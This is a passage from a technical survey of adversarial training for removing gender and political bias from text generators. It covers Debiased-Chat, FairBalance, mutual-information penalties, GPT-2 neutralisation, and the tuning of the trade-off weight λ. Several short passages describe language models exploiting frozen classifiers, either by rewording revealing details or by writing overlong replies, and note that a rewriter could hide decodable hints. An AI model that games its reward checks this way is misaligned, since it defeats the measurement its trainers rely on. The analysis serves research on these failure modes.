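where $b$ is a typical reward for comparison. Suppose the generator writes four equally good replies to a message about a woman, and the classifier gives "woman" a probability of 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%. If the reward is minus that probability, the average is −0.7. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular version of the method, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Training then makes every token in the last reply more likely, including those that have nothing to do with gender. Such accidents average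 out only over many samples, and the generator has to write every one of them in full.

Finally, the adversary can take the generator's hidden states as input. These are continuous, so gradient reversal works as usual. This option needs the least compute because it doesn't require generating text during training. But it penalises the generator for representing the group internally, even if the text would not have revealed it.

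### Debiased-Chat

Debiased-Chat, a Twitter chatbot by Liu and colleagues, is the clearest early case of a text generator trained against a classifier that keeps learning. They wanted its replies to keep some signs of gender, because words like "she" and "actress" belong in a reply about a woman. So they divided the clues to gender into two kinds. "Unbiased gender features" are gendered terms and expressions used specifically for one gender. "Biased gender features" are insults, emotional language and loaded words associated with one gender, such as "jealous" in the reply about the woman on the football field.

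To teach a model this distinction without labelling every word, Liu and colleagues built a collection of utterances they took to be unbiased. They started with all the Twitter messages and replies that contained a male word or a female word but not both. They then removed any that were offensive, were strongly positive or negative, or contained a career or family word, which left 288,255 utterances.

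They trained a splitter on these, a network that compresses an utterance into two lists of numbers and reconstructs the utterance from both. One list, of 200 numbers, is meant to hold the unbiased gender features. The other, of 800, is meant to hold everything else, which the paper calls semantic features. Four small classifiers push each kind of information into its intended list.

| Input | What the classifier predicts | The splitter is trained so that it |
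|---|---|---|
| Gender features | Gender | succeeds |
| Semantic features | Gender | fails |
| Gender features | The utterance's other words | fails |
| Semantic features | The utterance's other words | succeeds |

The two classifiers that are supposed to fail are adversaries because they keep learning while the splitter changes. The training utterances contain few insults and little emotion, so the splitter should learn to treat "she" and "actress" as gender features but not "jealous". When it later processes a biased reply, it should place "jealous" among the semantic features, where an adversary can detect it.

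#### The loss and the training loop

The chatbot first trains normally. Its replies then go through the finished splitter, and two new classifiers predict the gender of the person in the message. $D_1$ works from the gender features and $D_2$ from the semantic features. The chatbot's loss is

$$L=L_{\text{MLE}}+k_1L_{D_1}+k_2L_{D_2}.$$

$L_{\text{MLE}}$ is the task loss, the cross-entropy on replies that people wrote. $L_{D_1}$ is the cross-entropy of $D_1$, so lowering it makes gender easier to predict from the gendered words. $L_{D_2}$ is meant to be lowest when $D_2$ gives each gender a probability of 50%. Both weights are 1. The paper prints $L_{D_2}$ as the entropy of the prediction and says that minimising it makes the prediction more even. Minimising entropy makes the prediction less even, so the formula needs a minus sign. Using it as printed would train the chatbot to reveal gender.

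```
train the chatbot normally on all conversations
repeat:
    2 times: sample replies to messages about men or women
             update D2 to predict gender from semantic features
    2 times: sample new replies, using Gumbel-Softmax
             update the chatbot and D1 together to lower L
    1 time:  train the chatbot normally on gender-free messages
until the chatbot passes the fairness test
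```

$D_1$ and the chatbot are trained toward the same outcome, so they are updated together, while $D_2$ is updated separately. The normal training at the end of each round stabilizes the process and preserves the chatbot's replies to messages that don't mention gender. The temperature starts at 1 and is divided by 1.1 every 200 steps, reaching its final value of about 0.29 after 2,600 steps.

The fairness test compares the replies to paired messages about men and women on offensiveness, positive tone, negative tone, career words and family words, and counts a difference as unfair if it is statistically significant at the 5% level. This is a weak rule for deciding when to stop training, because testing after every round and stopping at the first pass makes it more likely that the chosen round passed by chance, and almost any chatbot would pass on a small enough set of messages. The finished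 Twitter model failed on the 30,000 test pairs because it still gave significantly more positive replies about men (p = 0.008).

#### What changed in the replies

The table compares Debiased-Chat with two simpler methods on Twitter data. Data augmentation adds a copy of each gendered conversation with the genders swapped. Embedding regularisation moves the word vectors of pairs such as "he" and "she" closer together. Each cell gives the figure for messages about men, then for messages about women.

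| | Original | Data augmentation | Embedding regularisation | Debiased-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 17.5% / 22.3% | 30.8% / 32.1% | 24.1% / 24.1% | 12.8% / 13.3% |
| Positive replies | 12.2% / 4.6% | 3.0% / 2.8% | 5.2% / 5.2% | 3.3% / 2.9% |
| Negative replies | 0.4% / 1.9% | 0.6% / 0.5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 13.6 / 1.9 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
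| Family words per 1,000 replies | 31.7 / 149.9 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 7.1 / 7.1 | 3.5 / 3.8 |

Offensive replies fell for both genders, and the remaining gap of half a point isn't statistically significant. Reddit conversations gave a similar result, with offensive replies falling from 21.3% and 27.3% to 17.4% and 17.8%. Embedding regularisation, which gave near-identical replies to both genders, narrowed the gaps further.

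In the other rows, positive replies about men fell by almost three-quarters, and those about women fell too. The chatbot almost stopped mentioning family, with a drop of 97% in replies about women and 89% in replies about men. Most of the career words disappeared as well. The gaps closed largely because the chatbot gave fewer positive replies and mentioned family and career less. A reply that mentions a woman's mother is not biased, but the "unbiased" collection excluded every utterance with a family word.

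Liu and colleagues report that reply quality did not decline. The replies were more varied than the original model's, and their overlap with people's actual replies was slightly higher by one measure and slightly lower by two others. The overlap scores were so low for every model that they are little help in judging whether a reply made sense.

The splitter also left gender information in the semantic features. On utterances held out of its training, a fresh linear classifier predicted gender with 97.1% accuracy from the gender features and 68.0% from the semantic features. The paper calls the second figure "just slightly higher than random guess", but if the genders were equally common, it is 18 points above chance, and a stronger classifier might have done better. These utterances had all passed the filter for bias, so $D_2$ could probably predict gender better than chance from unbiased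 replies too, in which case the penalty also applied to ordinary content.

#### Who decided that "beautiful" is unbiased

One test message included the words "This poor boy is sick I feel so bad". Debiased-Chat replied "He is a very handsome man." When the message was about a girl, its reply said "she is a beautiful woman" twice. Unlike Debiased-Chat, the original chatbot had told the boy's friend that it was sorry. Liu and colleagues present the new replies as a success because the splitter had classified "handsome" and "beautiful" as unbiased gender features and the training encouraged them.

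The filter removes insults, strong emotion, career words and family words, but it has no rule about appearance. Enough utterances with "beautiful" evidently passed the filter for the splitter to learn that the word is associated with women. The system treats any clue to gender that survives the filter as unbiased, so "beautiful" counted as unbiased without anyone specifically deciding that it should, and $D_1$ rewarded the chatbot for using it. If a trainer considers comments on women's looks a stereotype, this system trains the chatbot to produce that stereotype.

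The definition is at least explicit and easy to change. According to the paper, a trainer with a different idea of bias only has to build a new collection, for example by adding appearance words to the filter. But a filter catches only what someone thought to list. Applying the same design to politics would require a list of legitimate differences between left-wing and right-wing text, which is much harder to agree on than a list of pronouns.

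### An adversary during pre-training

Liu and colleagues trained Debiased-Chat, a small network, from scratch. It takes less computation to start with a finished language model and continue its pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict missing words, with an adversary attached. Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT in *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*. BERT filled in masked words in the opening sentences of online biographies, while the adversary, connected to it by gradient reversal, used its hidden states to predict the subject's gender. Ernst and colleagues froze ten of BERT's layers and discarded the adversary after training, which took about 18 hours on one modest graphics processor.

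They then had BERT complete sentences about men and women and compared the sentiment (general tone) and regard (attitude towards the person) of the results. The figures below are z-scores, which divide the gap between the genders by its standard error. A score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Negative regard | Positive regard | Perplexity |
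|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 2.81 | 5.43 | 1.43 | 4.20 | 14.07 |
| Extra training, no adversary | 3.30 | 2.61 | 0.80 | 4.34 | 9.72 |
| Adversary, λ = 1 | 0.95 | 3.02 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 9.78 |
| Adversary, λ = 3 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 9.96 |
| Real endings from Wikipedia | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.31 | 3.04 | – |

The second row is the right comparison because it separates the adversary's effect from that of the extra training. Compared with that row, the adversary clearly reduced the gaps in negative sentiment and positive regard. It did little for positive sentiment, where both debiased models still showed a significant gap, and there was hardly any gap in negative regard to begin with. Perplexity rose very little. Tripling λ made two of the four gaps larger and two smaller, but the λ = 3 model also trained on 50% more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

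The last row is relevant to accuracy because Wikipedia's own sentences show a significant gap in positive regard, while the λ = 1 model's output is much more even. Wikipedia's editors may write about women and men differently for no good reason, or the people described may have had different careers and honours. The adversary could not distinguish between these two explanations.

The reduction in bias partly carried over when Ernst and colleagues retrained the models to predict people's professions, but accuracy fell. The experiment is limited evidence about chatbots because BERT was built to fill in missing words, not to write text, and nobody trained a classifier on the finished sentences to see whether gender was easier or harder to predict from them.

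### Rewriting slanted text and back again

A system that rewrites existing text more clearly needs to keep the content, but few sentences exist in both a biased and a neutral version. In *Bias Neutralization in Non-Parallel Texts*, Madanagopal and Caverlee (2023) trained their system, FairBalance, on unpaired Wikipedia sentences, 201,175 biased and 296,504 neutral. It targets subjective wording rather than a group or party, so "John is a great actor" should become "John is an actor".

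FairBalance has two generators. One makes biased sentences neutral, and the other makes neutral sentences biased. Training combines three losses:

- An adversarial loss, which is low when a bias classifier accepts the rewritten sentence as neutral (or as biased, in the other direction).
- A cycle loss, which is low when the second generator can turn the rewritten sentence back into the original.
- An identity loss, which is low when a sentence that is already neutral comes through unchanged.

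A separate tagger also marks the words that look biased, to guide the generator's edits. The paper calls the system adversarial, but the bias classifier's weights are frozen, so it doesn't learn as the generator trains. The paper also describes feeding the classifier the 50 most recent rewrites to prevent oscillation. This helps a classifier that is still learning, but it has no obvious purpose here.

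| | Rated neutral by classifier | Word overlap with reference (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 12.9 | 100 |
| Deleting listed words | 39.5 | 79.7 |
| Classifier loss only | 59.9 | 30.8 |
| With tagger | 67.3 | 23.6 |
| With cycle loss | 66.9 | 40.3 |
| FairBalance (both) | 69.8 | 51.4 |

With the classifier loss alone, training took weeks and the generator at first repeated words. The cycle loss did the most to preserve the content. Human judges broadly agreed with these results. On a scale from −2 to 2, where lower means less biased, they rated FairBalance −0.89 and the version with only the classifier loss −0.07.

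But the cycle loss penalises complete neutralisation. If the neutral version contains no trace of "great", the second generator cannot tell whether the original contained "great", "mediocre" or neither. The first generator can lower the loss by leaving a hint in the neutral sentence, such as an unusual word choice, that the second generator can decode. Madanagopal and Caverlee acknowledge a related limitation, that the cycle forces the two mappings to be inverses of each other. An attacker trained on the rewritten sentences could learn to detect such hints, but the frozen classifier cannot.

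In 2017, Shetty and colleagues used a cycle loss with classifiers that kept learning. Their blog rewriter had a separate network for each direction, with a shared encoder. Training alternated between the rewriters and the classifiers, one small batch each, and used Gumbel-Softmax to pass gradients through the generated text. The cycle loss measured how probable the original sentence was under the reverse network, so the sentence did not have to be reconstructed word for word. The researchers also tried to disguise speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, which their classifier could tell apart perfectly. Every version of the system and a simple baseline without adversarial training brought the classifier below chance, but all lost much more of the meaning than on the blogs. There were only 372 speeches and the two speakers were very different, so disguising the speaker required changing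 much of the content.

### Estimating the information directly

Against a weak classifier, the usual penalty understates how much the text reveals. Wang, Cheng and Henao (2023), in *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization*, tried to avoid this by minimising an upper bound on the mutual information:

$$I(X;Z)\le E_{\text{matched}}\big[\ln p(z\mid x)\big]-E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\ln p(z\mid x)\big].$$

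The first average pairs each text with its own group, and the second pairs it with the group of a randomly chosen text. The more the texts reveal about group, the more probable the true labels are compared with the shuffled ones. For the two-reply chatbot that sent reply A to 80 of 100 users in one group and 40 of 100 in the other, the averages are −0.607 and −0.786 nats. The bound is their difference, 0.179 nats, about twice the true leak of 0.086. When the chatbot sends A to 60 users in each group, the bound and the true leak are both zero.

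In practice, $p(z\mid x)$ is unknown, so a small predictor estimates it and is updated at every training step. This predictor is effectively still an adversary. The guarantee also depends on it. If the predictor always outputs 50%, the supposed upper bound is zero, however much the text leaks.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by training an extra layer on top of it. The protected attribute was the gender that a sentence mentions most, and the predictor worked from hidden states. GPT-2's own sentences were poor training data because, by an estimate the paper cites, only 6.75% of its completions about occupations lean towards either gender. The researchers instead used existing human text and weighted each sentence, so that one twice as probable under the debiased model as under the original counts double. Weighting existing text also removes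 the need to sample words during training.

When trained on the fairness loss alone, the model tended to write sentences like "She is known for his way of being a doctor", because mixing pronouns makes gender unpredictable. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues added a KL penalty that keeps the debiased model close to the original. The penalty applies only to the choice among gendered words, and only after the sentence has mentioned a gender. Applying it to the whole vocabulary gave worse results, since it would also preserve the original model's preference for "nurse" over "doctor" after "she". Ordinary training on sentences that favour neither gender protected the rest of the model's language.

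They tested the model on prompts about 18 kinds of work, such as nursing and metalworking. They calculated a score by dividing the number of sentences about the less common gender by the number about the more common one, so a score of 1 means the numbers are equal.

| | All fields | Science and technology | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 29.4 |
| Removing a linear gender direction | 0.52 | 0.26 | 32.0 |
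| Training on gender-balanced predictions | 0.81 | 0.81 | 32.4 |
| Mutual information, no sentence weights | 0.82 | 0.77 | 31.4 |
| Mutual information | 0.84 | 0.79 | 31.4 |

The method improves greatly on GPT-2 with little loss of fluency, but it is only slightly better than the best competing method. The sentence weights, which the paper presents as a major contribution, add only about 0.01.

The test also measures something different from the objective. Suppose a model wrote nine sentences about men for every one about women, in every occupation. Gender and occupation would be independent, so the mutual information would be zero, but the score would be 0.11. A score of 1 requires as many sentences about women as about men in both metalworking and nursing, regardless of who does those jobs. The score doesn't measure whether the model describes male and female metalworkers the same way.

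### Large language models

BERT and GPT-2 are very small by current standards. Few systems from 2025 or 2026 update both a large language model and an opposing classifier, and none of the closest examples does so to remove demographic or political bias from generated text. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier adversarial text generators relied on reinforcement learning to work around discrete tokens and stayed small. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) trains a gender adversary alongside its main model, but that model outputs a hiring score rather than text.

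The work with the most similar purpose comes from privacy research, where language models rewrite text to hide facts about its author. Most of these systems do not use an adversary that keeps learning. *AgentStealth* (2025) rewards the rewriter when a fixed attacker predicts these facts incorrectly. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trains a single model on stored examples of both anonymisation and attacks.

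In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) show a weakness of training against a frozen attacker. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite text so as to hide eight attributes of the writer, including age and gender, from a frozen copy of itself. When the reward penalised only correct guesses, the rewriter learned to keep a revealing detail and reword it just enough to mislead the copy. On the harder of two test sets, a stronger model still inferred 43.0% of the attributes, compared with 37.7% when the reward penalised every confident guess. Lighter editing may explain part of that difference, because the rewriter trained with the first reward also preserved more of the text's quality. An adversary that kept learning might have learned to recognise the reworded details.

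The best evidence that such training can work at scale comes from training one model to imitate another. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained open models with up to 14 billion parameters to write like GPT-5. A classifier learned to tell GPT-5's replies from the student model's, and its score was the student's reward under GRPO. When they froze the classifier, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled GPT-5's. When the classifier kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Both the student and the classifier needed a warm-up first. Without the classifier's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it got from copying GPT-5's replies alone, whereas the full method scored 50.8.

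A trainer could adapt this design by having the classifier predict whether a reply was about a man or a woman, or which side the questioner supported. The trainer could also borrow precautions from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which updates the classifier several times per generator step because a single update lets it fall behind the generator and makes the reward noisy. The paper also caps the rewards and keeps old outputs for the classifier to train on.

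Training the classifier on old outputs can hide bias in the current ones. Suppose the two-reply chatbot first gives reply A 80% of the time for one group and 40% for the other, then reverses those rates. In an equal mixture of old and new replies, the rate is 60% for both groups. A classifier trained on that mixture would find no pattern, so the penalty would vanish even though the current replies revealed the group as much as before. Recent replies should therefore make up most of the classifier's training data.

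Adversarial training is also easier to set up for imitation than for debiasing. In imitation, the student can fool the classifier only by writing what the teacher might have written, which preserves the content. Fooling a bias classifier doesn't require the generator to preserve content.

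## Setting the trade-off weight

The trade-off weight λ decides how much task performance the generator gives up to make the group harder to predict. It works as an exchange rate. With the bias penalty in nats, λ = 2 means that training accepts a change that removes 0.1 nats of information about the group if the change adds less than 0.2 to the task loss, and rejects it if it adds more. Once training has settled, any further small cut in the penalty would cost λ times as much in task loss:

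$$-\frac{dL_{\text{task}}}{dL_{\text{bias}}}=\lambda.$$

The trade-off weight sets how much task performance the trainer will give up for a given reduction in bias. It does not fix how much bias remains, because that also depends on how much performance is lost in removing it.

### The cost of closing a gap

Take the rates of the two-reply chatbot again, and let accurate text use a certain phrase 80% of the time for one group and 40% for the other. The generator uses it at rates $p$ and $q$, and its task loss is the summed squared departure from the accurate rates, $(p-0.8)^2+(q-0.4)^2$. Let the bias penalty be λ times the squared gap, $(p-q)^2$. At the minimum both derivatives are zero:

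$$2(p-0.8)+2\lambda(p-q)=0,\qquad 2(q-0.4)-2\lambda(p-q)=0.$$

Adding the two equations shows that $p+q$ stays at 1.2, so the rates move towards each other by equal amounts. Subtracting them gives the gap that remains, $g=p-q$:

$$g=\frac{0.4}{1+2\lambda}.$$

At λ = 0.5 the rates are 70% and 50%, a gap of 0.2. At λ = 2 they are 64% and 56%, a gap of 0.08. The gap never reaches zero, and even at λ = 100 it is 0.002. This is because the task loss equals $(0.4-g)^2/2$, so each further reduction of the same size in the gap raises the task loss by more than the one before, while lowering the squared-gap penalty by less.

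If the penalty is λ times the gap itself, narrowing the gap by a given amount lowers the penalty equally, however small the gap already is. The remaining gap is $0.4-\lambda$ until λ reaches 0.4, and zero for any larger value.

The information penalty from the min-max objective behaves like the squared penalty, because the mutual information in this example is about $0.52g^2$ nats for small gaps. The last column below uses the exact formula for mutual information.

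| λ | Gap left, squared-gap penalty | Gap left, plain-gap penalty | Gap left, information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |

These formulas are the same whether the gap reflects bias or fact. The phrase might be advice to see a doctor about a symptom that is twice as common in the first group. At λ = 2, 16 of every 100 people in that group then miss advice they should have had, and 16 of every 100 in the other group get it needlessly. Or the phrase might be a remark about someone's looks, and the 80% and 40% might only reflect what people on Twitter tend to say. The generator still ends up at 64% and 56%, but the rise in task loss now measures only how far it has moved from biased data. No value of λ separates the two cases, so the trainer has to change what the penalty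 measures, for example by comparing only people who have the symptom.

### Why one system's λ fails in another

The formula also shows why a value of λ tuned on one dataset can be wrong for another. To leave a gap of 0.05, λ must be 3.5 if the accurate rates differ by 0.4, but only 0.5 if they differ by 0.1.

The effect of a given λ also depends on how the task loss and the penalty are measured. Some training code averages the task loss over the tokens in a reply, and some sums it. For a 100-token reply, the sum is 100 times the average, so the same λ has a hundredth of the effect. Switching the information penalty from nats to bits changes only the base of the logarithm, but it shrinks the gap at λ = 2 from 0.13 to 0.10. The choice of classifier matters too, because a weak one gives a smaller penalty for the same text. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue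 that because of this kind of dependence, a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own and rarely transfers between problems.

Workable values of the trade-off weight λ differ widely between systems. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) reports that, in a recommender system with adversaries, 0.001 worked best and reduced overall utility by 2.1%, while 0.01 made every metric worse and 0.1 made training unstable. Elazar and Goldberg used a default of 1 for text classifiers, and training broke down only above 5.

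In reinforcement learning, λ can have no effect. If all the replies to a message get the same task reward, their total rewards differ only by λ times the difference in their bias penalties. GRPO divides those differences by the rewards' standard deviation, which is also proportional to λ, so λ cancels out. The four replies in the earlier example would get the same normalized scores whether λ was 1 or 0.001. A tiny λ therefore penalizes bias as strongly as a large one whenever the task rewards are equal, which is likely to include many cases where one reply has left out an accurate detail.

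Changing the weights may also have less effect than expected when one goal is easier than the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to be brief, but its accuracy fell at first. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on competition problems by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

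They did better when they gave the brevity reward only to correct answers. With their own training algorithm, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After that change, lowering the weight steadily loosened the length limit, as expected. Hiding a group is probably also an easy goal, since one bland sentence achieves it. A trainer could therefore reward neutrality only in replies that pass a quality check, or multiply the two rewards instead of adding them, as Phan and colleagues do.

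### GPT-2 and a weight that adjusts itself

In 2021 Liu, Jia and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 politically neutral using a trade-off weight, λ, that changed during the procedure. Their model had only 355 million parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show unusually clearly what a sweep over λ can and can't reveal.

The prompts contained a first name, a US state or a political topic. The original model continued the prompt "I want to talk about marijuana, because" with "I believe it should be legal and not regulated." The classifier that supplied the reward was built on GPT-2's own encoder, and the one that measured the result was built on XLNet, a different language model. Both were trained on articles from the same ten news outlets, labelled with the outlet's leaning, so they shared a definition of bias despite their different designs. Text that merely lost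 some outlet's house style could therefore score well with both.

Neither classifier kept learning, so the one that supplied the reward was a fixed judge. For each token, the reward was minus the logarithm of the probability that this judge gave to whichever side it favoured:

$$r=-\ln\max(q,\,1-q).$$

The reward is 0.01 when the classifier is 99% sure of a side, 0.36 at 70%, and peaks at 0.69 when the classifier is at 50%. Like the confusion loss, it gives the generator no incentive to make the classifier favor the opposite side. The reward at each point was averaged over the latest six tokens, with more weight on recent ones. A second version of the method replaced the classifier with lists of 250 liberal and 250 conservative words, and rewarded tokens that were far from both lists and equally far from each.

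The procedure then maximised

$$\lambda_t R-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{debiased}).$$

There is no separate task loss, so doing the task well means staying close to what GPT-2 would have written. After each round, the algorithm halved λ if the divergence was at least twice a target value and doubled it if the divergence was at most half the target. The classifier version's target was 0.05, so it halved λ at 0.10 or above and doubled it at 0.025 or below.

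This rule adjusts λ based on how far the debiased text drifts from GPT-2's text, without measuring bias. If GPT-2's text is already neutral, the debiased version stays close to it and λ keeps doubling. This is harmless as long as the judge gives each label 50% on such text. But if the judge confidently labels a recipe conservative, λ keeps doubling until the recipe changes.

#### The sweep

The main measure, indirect bias, compares the measuring classifier's scores for one kind of prompt, such as those with male names, with its scores for all prompts of that type. It is zero when the two distributions match, so a model that wrote liberal text about everybody would get a perfect score. Each cell below gives indirect bias, then perplexity. The first column gives the starting value of λ, which the algorithm could change afterwards.

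| Starting λ | Names (gender) | States | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 / 27.9 | 1.24 / 23.9 | 0.78 / 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 / 53.4 | 1.14 / 46.9 | 0.68 / 74.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 / 55.3 | 0.91 / 49.2 | 0.53 / 78.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 / 57.1 | 0.79 / 50.7 | 0.45 / 79.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 / 57.5 | 0.68 / 52.7 | 0.47 / 80.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 / 56.7 | 0.56 / 53.1 | 0.36 / 83.7 |

For gender prompts, perplexity nearly doubles as λ goes from 0 to 0.1 and then barely changes, while bias keeps falling. That first step accounts for almost nine-tenths of the increase in perplexity but only a fifth of the reduction in bias. If the table is taken at face value, a small λ is the worst choice, and a trainer should either skip debiasing or set λ to 0.9.

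There are two reasons not to take the perplexity figures at face value. First, the self-adjusting rule holds the drift near its target whatever λ's starting value, which by itself would keep perplexity flat. Liu, Jia and colleagues suggest this explanation. Second, the figures come from small language models trained on GPT-2's original output, so they measure how much the new text differs from that output. Almost any intervention would make perplexity jump from the first row to the second, even one that improved the writing.

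#### What readers thought

Liu, Jia and colleagues also had 170 people rate paragraphs from 1 to 7 for bias (7 is extremely biased) and readability (7 is very readable). For comparison, the table includes a simpler method that replaces listed partisan words with similar words meant to be neutral.

| | Indirect bias | Perplexity | Bias rating by people | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.313 | 28.7 | 4.72 | 4.33 |
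| Word replacement | 1.170 | 41.3 | 4.38 | 3.81 |
| Word lists as reward | 0.631 | 63.7 | 4.15 | 4.46 |
| Classifier as reward | 0.339 | 62.5 | 4.25 | 4.93 |

Readability rose significantly with the classifier's reward even though perplexity more than doubled, so perplexity was a poor measure of quality here. Using it to choose λ would have meant rejecting text that readers preferred.

Measured bias and people's ratings of bias also differ. Using the classifier's reward cut measured bias by 74% but lowered people's ratings by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The word-list version got slightly better human ratings despite having nearly twice as much measured bias. Crude word replacement removed only 11% of measured bias but achieved about 70% of the best classifier version's improvement in human ratings.

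Part of the mismatch arises because indirect bias compares groups of texts, whereas people judged single paragraphs, and a paragraph about voting may never feel "extremely unbiased" to anyone. That difference doesn't explain why the two measures rank the methods differently. More likely, much of the 74% consists of features that classifiers trained on those ten outlets respond to but readers don't notice. The fall in ratings is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, and it is the better estimate of what the method achieved.

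### Finding a value by experiment

Since λ can't be copied from elsewhere or derived in advance, the trainer has to search for it. A sensible search begins with a warm-up. The generator first trains without any penalty, and the classifier trains on the generator's output, because a classifier that is still guessing sends back noise. Then λ rises from zero. With gradient reversal, Ganin and colleagues used

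$$\lambda(t)=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10t}}-1,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The weight is 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 at the halfway point. Multiplying the formula by a constant gives the same ramp up to any other final value.

The other settings, such as the learning rate, should stay the same throughout the search so that differences between runs come from λ. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) tunes them at λ = 0 and then trains models at every λ from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. But a learning rate chosen without a penalty may be too high once the penalty is added. If training collapses at a large λ, a lower learning rate is worth trying before ruling out that weight.

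Steps of 0.05 work well when the penalty's rough scale is known. For a new generator, the first pass should increase the weight by factors of ten, from perhaps 0.0001 to 10, and a second pass should use finer steps over the range where the results change most. For each finished model, the developer then trains a new attacker and plots the attacker's accuracy against text quality. Any model off the Pareto frontier can be discarded.

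Zhao and colleagues published the numbers for such a plot using census data. The task is to predict income while hiding sex. Always guessing "man" would be right about 67% of the time. Each cell gives the accuracy for income, then for sex.

| λ | Gradient reversal | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% / 74.1% | 85.0% / 74.1% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% / 66.8% | 85.0% / 66.8% |
| 1 | 84.5% / 66.8% | 84.8% / 66.3% |
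| 5 | 83.9% / 67.6% | 84.6% / 67.4% |

With either method, λ = 5 gives lower income accuracy than λ = 1 and hides sex less well, so it can be ruled out. With gradient reversal, λ = 1 can be ruled out too, because it gives lower income accuracy than λ = 0.1 and hides sex no better. The smallest weight tried gave nearly all of the benefit, so a second search should cover weights between 0 and 0.1. A third method, entropy maximisation, became unstable at large λ.

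Some weights can be worse than doing nothing. *FairPOT* (2025), which adjusts risk scores after training, shows settings that both lower accuracy and widen the gap between groups. A trainer who tried only one such value might conclude that the method was useless.

#### Choosing a point on the frontier

The frontier rules out bad options but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to use. Wang and colleagues plotted one for their debiased GPT-2 by setting the weight on ordinary language modelling to 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They chose 2, without combining fairness and fluency into one score, because it is unclear how much fluency an increase in fairness is worth. Adding the KL penalty on gendered words then gave a better trade-off than the same weight without it. A better loss function can therefore achieve trade-offs that tuning λ alone cannot.

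*BLIND* (2022) uses a single score, the straight-line distance from an ideal model with the highest accuracy seen and no unfairness. The units therefore determine how the score weighs accuracy against fairness. Suppose one model loses 1 point of accuracy and leaks 4, while another loses 3 and leaks 2. Their distances are 4.1 and 3.6, so the second ranks higher. If leakage is counted in units twice as large, the distances become 2.2 and 3.2, so the first ranks higher.

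Fixing a limit before seeing any results is more honest than choosing one afterwards, because a later limit tends to be set to suit the model the trainer already prefers. The limit might be that the attacker scores at most 2 points above chance, in which case the trainer takes the model with the best text among those that meet it. Where accuracy matters more than concealment, the trainer should instead limit the drop in the share of correct answers, for example to half a point, and take the model that leaks least among those that meet that limit.

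Every point also needs several runs with different random seeds, because adversarial training is erratic. *BLIND* reports abandoning it as "highly unstable and impractical" for its task. If 20 values of λ are equally good and attacker accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking of 20 single runs will on average appear 1.9 points better than it is. The trainer should average over seeds, choose λ on one set of texts and report the result on another.

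### Changing the weight during training

This takes a lot of compute because each point on the plot requires at least one full training run. Recent work on language models with multiple rewards therefore tries to adjust the weights during training.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, observe that models learn different rewards at different speeds. Once a model has mastered one reward, the remaining differences between its replies are mostly noise, and a fixed weight keeps feeding that noise into training. Their method weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean within the current batch, so rewards that still vary a lot count for more. On a tool-use benchmark, the method improved on fixed weights by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, but it adds almost no computation.

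When the rule is applied to debiasing and all the replies reveal the group equally little, the bias reward hardly varies and its weight falls towards zero. The signal can then return unchecked until replies differ again. The rule also doesn't determine how important neutrality is. A trainer can set this by multiplying the bias reward by a priority weight, which plays the same role as λ.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers two approaches. The first keeps weights chosen by people but increases the whole reward whenever the latest model extends the frontier. On maths problems, with accuracy as the priority and GRPO as the algorithm, it raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and made answers shorter and clearer. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. The second approach drops the human weights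 and shifts effort towards whichever goal currently contributes most to overall improvement. That is reasonable for accuracy and brevity, but in debiasing the trainer should decide how much accurate content to trade for concealment, and this approach would make that depend on how easy each goal is to learn.

### Setting a limit and letting λ follow

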